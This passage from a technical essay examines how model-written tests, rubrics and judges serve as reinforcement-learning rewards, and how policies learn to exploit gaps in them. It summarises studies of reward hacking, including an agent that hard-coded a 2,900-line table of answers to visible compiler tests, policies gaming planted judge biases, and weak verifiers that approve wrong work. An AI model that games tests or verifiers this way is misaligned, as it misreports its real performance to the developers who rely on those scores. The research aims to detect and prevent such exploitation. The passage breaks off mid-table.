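On very hard tasks, the same-family author's accuracy falls by another 20 points, and the unrelated author's by only 10 because it was already lower. The same-family author is now below its break-even accuracy of about 55%, so its tests favour faulty work. The unrelated author is still above its break-even accuracy of 14%.

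A negative margin is worse than having no test, which only means that the policy learns nothing from the task. When the margin is −0.05, wrong attempts earn more reward on average than correct ones, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training then increases the share of wrong attempts. The unrelated author's margin of 0.04 favors correct attempts but gives a weak training signal. If half the attempts are correct, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is about 0.1, compared with 2 for a perfect reward. A developer would probably do better to leave such tasks out than to use tests from either author.

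The table also holds the overlap between models fixed, which is unrealistic because difficult tasks make models fail together. The specification results show this for criterion authors from three developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, failed on about 129 of the 581 problems. At least one of Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct specification for only 34 of those (26%), compared with 81% of the problems Gemini got right. All three failed on 95 problems, when about 27 would be expected if their failures were independent. The counts don't show whether the models made the same mistake, and some problems may have been nearly impossible to express in the required language.

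If shared mistakes become more common as tasks get harder, the second flip may never happen. For example, if wrong work passed 20% of the unrelated author's wrong tests on very hard tasks, instead of 10%, the unrelated author's margin would fall from 0.04 to −0.04, close to the same-family author's.

### Writing tests for harder problems

Real authors get worse as tasks get harder. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications that were correct fell from 90% on the easiest contest problems to 62% on hard ones and 50% on the hardest, though there were few problems in that last group. Codex's share fell from 73% on the easiest to 27% on the hardest. The gap between the two models was 17 points on the easiest problems and 23 on the hardest, much smaller than the 40 points in the "hard" row of the table. A developer who can choose between two strong models may therefore lose only a moderate amount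 of competence at any level of difficulty.

Complicated requirements also make generated tests worse. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the accuracy of generated tests fell from 95% for requirements with one signal to 75% for those with up to four and 60% for those with more. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that some contest problems were left with no usable tests because the models could not build the intricate inputs they needed.

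A model that writes tests misses more faulty programs on harder problems, even if it never states a wrong expected result. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write test inputs and took the expected outputs from human-written solutions, so GPT-4o chose only the cases. In one method, GPT-4o wrote the inputs directly. A fuller method added inputs from programs that GPT-4o wrote, some of them designed to break faulty solutions it had imagined. The table shows how many of the passing programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model were correct under each method.

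| Difficulty level | Correct among passing, direct inputs | Correct among passing, fuller method | False passes, direct relative to fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 88% | 95% | About 3 times |
| 2 | 44% | 95% | About 24 times |
| 3 | 29% | 71% | About 6 times |
| 4 and above | 8% | 56% | About 15 times |

The first two columns of percentages exaggerate the decline in the tests, because the Qwen model also solves fewer hard problems, so a larger share of the programs tested are wrong. The last column avoids this by comparing the two methods on the same programs. Direct inputs did far more relative damage above the easiest level, although the damage did not increase steadily with difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the tests both times, so how a developer asks for tests can matter as much as which model writes them.

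He and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 problems with each of two sets of tests. With the fuller method's tests, its success rate on 105 other problems rose from 38.5% to 39.4%. With weaker tests from an older dataset called TACO, it fell to 37.0%. These differences amount to one or two problems. The result for ten attempts per problem is more convincing, since success rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with the better tests but only to 57.1% with TACO's.

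### Rubrics that stronger models barely improve

Using a stronger model to write rubrics may help surprisingly little. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks better, for instance because it is longer. A model wrote a rubric from the instruction alone and used it to choose between the two responses. In a second condition, the same model used a rubric written by people.

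| Model | Accuracy without a rubric | With its own rubric | With a human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics added 22 to 28 points for all seven models tested, weak or strong. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4o-mini by about 14 points when each wrote its own rubric. Much of that lead probably came from applying the rubric better, because Gemini still led by 9 points when both used human rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports the same plateau for a newer model, GPT-5.4, which reached 60.3% on this benchmark with its own rubrics. Choosing rubrics by how well they separated difficult pairs of responses raised a weaker model's accuracy by 23.8 points, to within 0.3 points of human rubrics. The models' own rubrics were worse mostly because the models lacked information about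 which requirements matter.

In one example, a user asks how much 120,000 will produce in savings over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects a response that asks and accepts one that assumes 3%. The margin is negative on that task. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that model-written rubrics may be worse than no rubric. The averages in *RubricBench* don't support this for judging, since every model did better with its own rubric than without one. But GPT-4o-mini's judgments would be worse than no reward if used as one, because they picked the better response 46.7% of the time, and a coin toss would pick it half the time.

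A weaker unrelated author would cost little competence on such tasks, but only because the strong author isn't good at them either.

### When a stronger judge helps

The most detailed study of difficulty, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested models as judges. It used 15 models and 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Every model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate. Each model then judged a sample of the answers without seeing a reference answer.

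Harder problems mainly made the judges reject more correct answers. Difficulty had no consistent effect on their ability to reject wrong answers, except in two models that reasoned at length, which also caught more errors on easier problems. Case studies suggest that judges reject correct answers because they often solve the problem themselves, get it wrong, and compare results. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. A criterion author that fixes an expected result in advance runs the same risk, so this finding probably applies to it too.

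The same habit can make a judge worse than chance when few answers are possible. On a question with three options, a judge that always gets it wrong rejects every correct answer. It also accepts about half the wrong answers because they match its own, so its margin is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance results on hard questions of this kind, but not on questions with ten options or open-ended answers. Tests of the refund rule carry a similar risk because the rule has only two outcomes.

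A judge's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, and judging improved steadily with ability there. On problems they solved only 10 to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, a margin of 0.3, and in the other subjects it stayed flat. Medium tasks also supply much of the useful reward, since the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails them.

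A better policy also makes errors that are harder to catch. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Some of that gap may arise because Qwen3 and the judge come from the same developer. But nearly all the judges, including unrelated ones, showed the same decline, so strength must explain part of it. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, whereas weak ones contradict themselves.

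Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as judges that filter out the answers they reject. The two performed similarly on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from a strong model, where filtering with either judge usually raised accuracy by 10 points or less. Easy problems left few wrong answers to remove, and on hard ones neither judge could tell right from wrong well. Similar performance may justify using the cheaper judge, but it doesn't mean that judge will provide a good reward. Where both are poor, the developer needs better criteria or different tasks.

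### Weak judges in frontier mathematics

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematics that was too hard for many of them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. Other models then judged each step.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Margin |
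|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 0.09 |

The weak judges approved almost everything. Llama 3.3 was unrelated to all three models that wrote the solutions, but it missed nine in ten wrong steps, so its independence was of little use. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solution writers, also struggled to find errors in the other two's work, while all three judges found Claude's errors easier to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini both caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other models'. Gemini could have missed its own errors because it had the same blind spots when judging as when writing, but GPT-5 also had trouble with Gemini's solutions, so the errors in them may have been subtle.

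The percentages are out of date, because these models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones are much better at mathematics. The pattern should matter wherever a policy is much more capable than its judge. It applies less directly to models that write criteria, which fail differently. A weak judge that approves everything rewards mistakes, whereas the faulty checks in VerifierBench mostly rejected good work and so wasted tasks.

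Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful about weaker judges because, on most problems, models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier than solving, because a judge that approves every step without checking it still agrees with the mathematicians on all the correct ones. Its grading score therefore equals the share of steps that were written correctly.

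### What to measure before choosing

Running both authors' criteria on correct and faulty work by the policy also shows which part of the table applies, provided the developer sorts the tasks by difficulty. The verdicts on the work should come from people or a trusted reference solution, and the authors should write their criteria without seeing it. For each level of difficulty, the developer records:

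- how often the policy succeeds;
- how often each author's criteria accept correct work and how often they accept wrong work;
- how many tasks have criteria that reject every correct attempt, or that wrong work passes more often than correct work;
- which kinds of mistake get through.

The policy's success rate alone is a poor way to sort the tasks, because easy problems can be hard to specify. Gemini got one in ten specifications wrong even on the easiest contest problems. Also sorting them by how often the models write correct criteria would show which tasks are beyond the models' competence.

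The success rate does show whether a better author could help at all. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) makes this distinction for models that use tests they wrote to choose among their own programs. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the main obstacle was tests that couldn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the models also often failed to produce any correct program, even after many attempts. Better tests can fix only the first problem. If the policy never succeeds at a task, every pass is a false pass, and even a perfect author can only stop the policy from learning something wrong.

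Small differences between test authors take a lot of data to detect. On the "hard" tasks in the table, the margins are 0.17 and 0.11. If each attempt comes from a different task and is run against one test from each author, the developer would need roughly 900 correct and 900 wrong attempts for that 0.06 gap to be twice its standard error. A smaller sample can still reveal a negative margin or a large gap, which are the results that should change the choice of author. The developer should give most weight to tasks the policy sometimes gets right, and repeat the measurement as the policy improves, since tasks that were too hard at the start of training may later supply most of the reward.

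## When the policy learns to exploit gaps in the criteria

A margin measured on the policy's current work can soon go out of date. The chance that wrong work passes a test depends on which mistakes the policy makes, and training makes the mistakes that pass more common. The policy's errors can therefore come to match those of the model that wrote the tests, even if they were unrelated at the start.

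### How training creates correlated errors

Suppose again that 10% of the agent's services have the calendar-day bug and 2% mishandle time zones. The same-family author's tests miss the calendar-day bug 90% of the time and the time-zone bug 10% of the time. The unrelated author's tests miss them 40% and 80% of the time, respectively. In a crude model of training, each round the developer discards the services that fail the tests, and the agent copies the rest. Correct services always pass.

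| Rounds of selection | Faulty services that pass, same-family author | Faulty services that pass, unrelated author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 47% |
| 1 | 88% | 51% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| Many | 90% | 80% |

The unrelated author's advantage falls from 30 points to 10 after training. The agent still makes the same kinds of mistakes, but a larger share of its faulty services now contain the bug that each author misses most often. An average overlap measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the overlap afterwards.

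The work can improve even as the overlap rises. After three rounds, the share of faulty services falls from 12% to 7.7% under the same-family author and to 1.9% under the unrelated one. A bug spreads only if it passes more often than the agent's average attempt. This can happen when the tests also reject correct work, so an author's false rejections make its false passes more dangerous. If the unrelated author's tests accept 70% of correct services, as in the tie, a time-zone bug that passes 80% of the time will displace the correct ones.

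Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems and tracked them through training. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation computer code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. Random errors only slowed learning. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen.

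Training can lead a policy to make the errors its verifier accepts, even when the two have nothing in common. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One grader used an arbitrary formula, covering 35% of all possible cases, to decide which wrong answers to accept, so its errors could not resemble any model's. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the wrong answers that the model trained with it gave to the training questions. The same effect appeared with real judges, which accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did.

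On new questions, the arbitrary grader's figure returned to about 35%, and the real judges' difference shrank to 3 points. The students had memorized which wrong answer earned a reward on each question. A grader's mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Its student then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known. Judges from four developers shared this tendency, so training with a majority vote of five judges produced almost the same refusal. These mistakes were false rejections, but misreading a refund rule is also a mistake about a whole kind of case.

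In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern for false passes. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the error rate fixed and varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, false passes made up 13% of rewarded answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, because the other problems penalized that answer. When all 64 accepted the same one, the average ended at 16%. One of the ten runs raised that average, and the median was 11%, but larger training steps clearly increased false passes. An author that misreads one rule in every task is therefore a greater concern for a developer than one that makes the same number of scattered mistakes.

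### The tie under training pressure

The margins of the two tied authors respond very differently once the policy starts to adapt:

| What the policy's wrong work has learned to pass | Same-family margin | Unrelated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (the tie) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Every wrong test (p00 = 1) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Every wrong test and every correct one (p00 = 1, p01 = 1) | −0.10 | −0.30 |

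The second row matches the cautious bound that Xu and colleagues use for test writers. It hurts the unrelated author far more than the same-family author, because 30% of the unrelated author's tests are wrong and the policy used to fail most of them. The unrelated author would have to write correct tests 84% of the time, instead of 70%, to match the same-family author again.

In the third row, the policy also exploits every omission, so its wrong work passes all the correct tests. The margin is then −(1 − p_u), which depends only on the share of the author's tests that are wrong. That share is three times as large for the unrelated author, so its margin is three times as far below zero. If the policy's wrong work already passes every wrong test, it only needs to pass 57% of the unrelated author's correct tests, or 89% of the same-family author's, to make the margin negative.

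This comparison assumes that the policy exploits gaps in both authors' tests equally, but it may find them more easily when the author is from its own model family. If training leaves mostly the bug that the policy shares with the same-family author, as in the earlier two-bug example, that author's margin falls towards −0.01. The unrelated author's margin stays at 0.39 if the policy has learned nothing new about that author's tests. The better choice therefore depends on how quickly the policy finds the gaps in each author's tests.

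### Which gaps a policy finds first

A gap in the criteria affects training only if the policy produces work that fits it and the verifier accepts that work. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the rates at which these two things happen to get a gap's "exposure". They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting of a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first taught it to produce 14 of these patterns at different rates. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of these runs.

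This is a reason to expect trouble from gaps in tests written by a model from the agent's own family. The agent already makes the calendar-day mistake in ten services out of a hundred, but the time-zone mistake in only two. If each author's tests always accepted that author's own mistake, the agent would be rewarded five times as often for the calendar-day bug as for the time-zone bug. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation began sooner roughly in proportion to exposure, so the agent might start exploiting the same-family author's gap in about a fifth of the time it would take to start exploiting the other author's.

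The unrelated author's advantage may not last. In four further runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that it produced often, although the judge accepted another pattern more readily. In three of those runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. Once an exploit appears in most of the policy's attempts, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it, and the policy's original habits matter less.

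Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't protect a judge either. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the less accurate model that judge was built from (93.3%) in only one. It never learned to exploit a judge on easy problems. When few attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a larger advantage, which was 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. Criterion authors also make the most mistakes on hard tasks.

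Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known bias in a rubric judge. The reward is the judge's normal score, plus 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. They tested four features (certain words, a rigid format, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself) on both instruction-following and medical tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

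The policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, because rewards for real quality then also reinforced the feature. Exploitation then grew at a rate that depended more on how well the policy could produce the feature. The policy produced the rigid format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias spread most slowly. Training with a planted bias could leave the policy worse than it was before training. On medical questions, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for praising itself.

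Neither study tests whether a policy more easily finds the gaps left by a related model. The policy and judges in CHERRL are all Qwen models, and at least five of Lyu and colleagues' seven judges are Qwen models or were built from them. The researchers also supplied the exploited patterns, whereas the argument about related models concerns mistakes that two models already share.

Gaps in real test suites can have less effect than these planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one copy of each model using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and another copy using about a hundred additional tests per task. Around 15% of the main model's programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. That share stayed nearly flat over 400 training steps, and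 it did not grow in 800-step follow-up runs with the other two models. On new tasks, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower when trained with the original tests than with the additional ones.

The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training preserved existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Zhang could also predict which tasks would have false passes by sampling 16 programs per task before training (rank correlation 0.80). If this held for larger models, a developer could measure an author's margin once and rely on it for a while. But the models were small, the tasks short and the training brief, and the gaps were in existing tests rather than in tests written by a model related to the policy.

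Zhang also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, two larger models from different developers, judge their own and each other's programs. Both had trouble telling their own false passes from correct work, but the other model did about as badly on the same programs. The main comparison did not settle whether the original author was at a disadvantage. It is therefore plausible that a policy exploits gaps sooner when a related model wrote the criteria, but no experiment has shown this.

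### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation as it developed under two verifiers of different strength. The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical and science questions without seeing the rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B decided which criteria each answer met. Both verifiers are OpenAI models unrelated to the policy, so the runs test the effect of the verifier's competence, not its independence from the policy. Both also used the same rubrics, so the comparison covers applying criteria, not writing them.

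GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and 0 otherwise. If the policy newly earned credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected 39 of them, the rate would be 39%.

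| Training verifier | Questions | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medical | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the policy's new gains in meeting the criteria were illusory. Larger Qwen policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points on medical questions, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

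Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because when real improvement slows, there are fewer legitimate new credits, and the share of false ones can rise even if their number does not. Results on HealthBench, which has human-written criteria, show that the policy did get worse under the weak verifier. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Under the strong verifier, the score rose until step 350 and then held. Each of the main results comes from a single training run.

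The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups. In 36%, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. These proportions hardly varied with the verifier, the subject or the stage of training. The groups are broad, so the verifiers could still have erred on different answers. If they erred on the same ones, switching to another unrelated verifier would remove fewer mistakes than a developer might hope.

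In an initial check on answers written before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which comes from the policy's own developer, wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria. The figure was 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for GPT-OSS-20B, which has fewer parameters than the Qwen model. The Qwen model may have been lenient towards answers from its own model family, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it on answers from other families. It wrongly rejected only 1% of criteria, so it may simply have approved nearly everything. The researchers did not train a policy with it as the grader.

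*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar failure with a small judge. Policies quickly earned higher rewards from an unmodified Qwen3-4B but improved little when GPT-OSS-120B graded them. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared two answers, in effect learned to write its own criteria by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met.

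These results are discouraging for a developer who would accept a weaker model to gain independence. GPT-4o-mini was unrelated to the policy, and the policy still learned to exploit it. A weak model writing the criteria might fail differently, since its tests would reject good work more often, but being unrelated to the policy would not protect it either.

### Rubrics that omit what matters

Even a strong verifier can only apply the criteria it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare a policy's answers to medical questions before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

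Training made the answers more complete but worse in other ways. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something unwanted was absent. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and lost little if some of that material was false.

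This result bears most closely on criterion authors because an automated system generated the rubrics from reference answers. In the terms used for the tie, these rubrics have a high p01. Most of their criteria may be right, but flawed work can satisfy them, and training makes such work more common. An author from another model family would help only if its criteria penalized padding and false claims. The study doesn't compare authors, so it gives no reason to expect an unrelated model to write such criteria more often than a related one.

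A better verifier reduced the harm. The panel's overall rating of the medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. For science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The judges without rubrics were also models, and they may value brevity more than patients or doctors do. HealthBench didn't show the same decline under the strong verifier, but about 76% of its rubric weight also rewards the presence of content, so it could miss the same flaws the rubrics miss.

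### Visible tests for long coding tasks

Omissions can do even more harm when an agent builds a large program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The agents could read and run visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. They added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

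Weaker and stronger agents alike passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests.

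Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but much of it reflects limited ability rather than cheating. In one database program, the code for each type of query worked on its own, but the parts could not share information. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Nothing suggests that the agent chose the weak design to exploit the tests. If the visible score were used as a reward, it would still reinforce that design as strongly as a working one.

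Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. An agent running OpenAI's Codex tool was asked to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

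Tests that combine features gave mixed results when added to the visible set. They cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. More complete criteria helped when the agent could already build the system but had lacked a reason to connect its parts. When the task was beyond the agent, it had more tests to satisfy one by one. A more competent author may therefore add little on tasks that the policy can't yet do. These agents all faced the same visible tests, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an author related to the policy would have left gaps that were easier to exploit.

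### Exploitation without training

Selection alone produced the table that replaced a compiler, since the model's weights had not changed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown the limits of such selection for short programs in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. If a developer samples programs until one passes the available tests, accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, as with Lu and colleagues' verifiers.

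Among programs that passed the standard tests, those written by weaker models failed a larger, hidden set of tests more often than those written by stronger models. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

Retrying also raises the risk of a false pass, because easy tasks tend to pass early and leave the hard ones for later attempts. Suppose that on a hard task 1% of attempts are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the tests. The first program to pass will then be wrong five times out of six. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. Their study used tests written by people and left open how model-written tests would change the results.

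Reinforcement learning repeats this selection and makes the selected behaviour more likely next time. Running both sets of criteria on the policy's current work would therefore reveal gaps the policy can already exploit, but not those it would find only after training had changed its behaviour.

### What decides whether a policy exploits a gap

An agent can store the answers to tests only if it can read the tests or find out what they contain. Hiding them prevents this, but the policy can still learn from the score. The Qwen policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments never saw a rubric during training and still exploited the weak verifier. Showing the policy the criteria also helps it do honest work. The reference panel judged that the untrained policy, when given the medical rubric as instructions, met more of it than the trained policy ever did without it. Hiding the criteria may work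 less well when their author and the policy come from the same model family, because the policy might anticipate what the author would test, but this is untested.

Whether the policy learns to exploit a gap depends partly on how often it tries. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before exploitation took hold. Each run included 76,800 attempts, so a gap that earned a reward once in a thousand attempts would have been rewarded about 77 times, probably too few for the policy to learn to exploit it. Training for longer or sampling more attempts per task gives the policy more chances to learn to exploit rarer gaps. This matters most when an unrelated model writes the criteria, because the policy seldom makes that model's mistakes at first.

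**The length of training affects the choice of author.** A trial of 50 steps would have missed all six cases of exploitation in CHERRL. A developer can't detect exploitation from the reward alone either, since the weak verifier's scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs kept rising until about the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Short training favours the unrelated author in the tie, if the policy finds gaps in a related author's criteria sooner. Longer training favours the more competent author, because the number of wrong and missing tests matters more. A developer should therefore compare authors over a run about as long as the real one.

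Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one fixed version of it. Closing a single gap may only redirect the policy to another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first, and it exploited another one just 10 and 20 steps later than before. Rubric dropout and adversarial test writers vary the criteria throughout training. But Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the policy adapt to each other, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from the task.

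## Ways to gain independence without choosing a weaker author

Switching to another developer's model is only one way to make the author's mistakes differ from the agent's. A developer can keep the strong author from the agent's model family and change what it sees, what it is rewarded for, or what it can check its answers against. The developer can also train an unrelated author until it is no longer weak, or use the two authors together.

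### Hiding the agent's code from the author

The easiest step is to have the author write its tests in a new conversation, from the specification alone. Konstantinou and colleagues measured the benefit by having five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta write tests for short Python tasks. For each task, they collected faulty programs and kept the one with the subtlest bug. A test caught the bug if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the bugs, compared with about 14% when the faulty code came earlier in the same conversation. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini.

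When a model could already see the faulty code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not close the gap either. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still caught fewer bugs than it did from the description alone.

Hiding the code makes it harder for the author to know where to look. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the bug less frequently than tests written with access to the code, but when they did, they were more likely to specify the right output.

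A new conversation stops the author from copying the agent's error, but the author can still misread the specification in the same way. Suppose the model makes the calendar-day mistake three times in ten. A fresh author would get the rule right seven times in ten, whereas one that had read the agent's service would probably copy its mistake. If the model misreads the rule 19 times in 20, a fresh conversation hardly helps. The developer can roughly tell which is true by asking the model about a few cancellations near the deadline in 20 separate conversations. A fresh reading may help if the answers vary, but if they are identical, the model is either reliably right or reliably wrong.

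A vague task description doesn't justify showing the code to the model that writes the tests. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions on one benchmark less specific, tests written from those descriptions alone still had a bug detection rate 11 to 14 percentage points higher than tests written from both the code and the original description.

### Rewarding the author for making the agent fail

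A fresh author may still not look very hard for the agent's mistakes. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues made finding them the author's objective. They started a coder and a test writer from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model and trained both on 9,688 Python problems. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The test writer reads the problem and one of the programs, and writes eight suites of five tests aimed at that program. It does this for every program.
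3. A reference solution runs each test's input. If the test writer predicted the wrong output, the reference solution's output replaces it. Duplicates and tests that crash are thrown out.
4. The coder's programs run on the corrected tests, and on a "mistake book" of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed.
5. Both models update on their rewards.

The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests:

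R_coder = ½(P_old + P_new)

The test writer earns more for valid tests and for new tests that are harder than the old ones:

R_tests = ½V + ½ · ½(P_old − P_new + 1)

V is the share of the test writer's tests that were valid as written, including the predicted output. Suppose the coder passes 60% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests were valid. The coder earns 0.5 and the test writer earns 0.7. If the new tests had been easy enough for the coder to pass them all, the coder would have earned 0.8 and the test writer 0.55.

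These opposing rewards guard against self-collusion. Methods that train one model in both roles usually prevent it by hiding the code during test writing, but this makes the tests generic. With separate rewards, the test writer can safely read the code. In one problem, the coder had to find every distinct set of three numbers from a list that add up to a given sum, and its program returned the same set more than once when the list contained repeated numbers. The dataset's own tests missed this bug, but the trained test writer learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose it.

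The table gives the coder's average score on three programming benchmarks.

| Coder size | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
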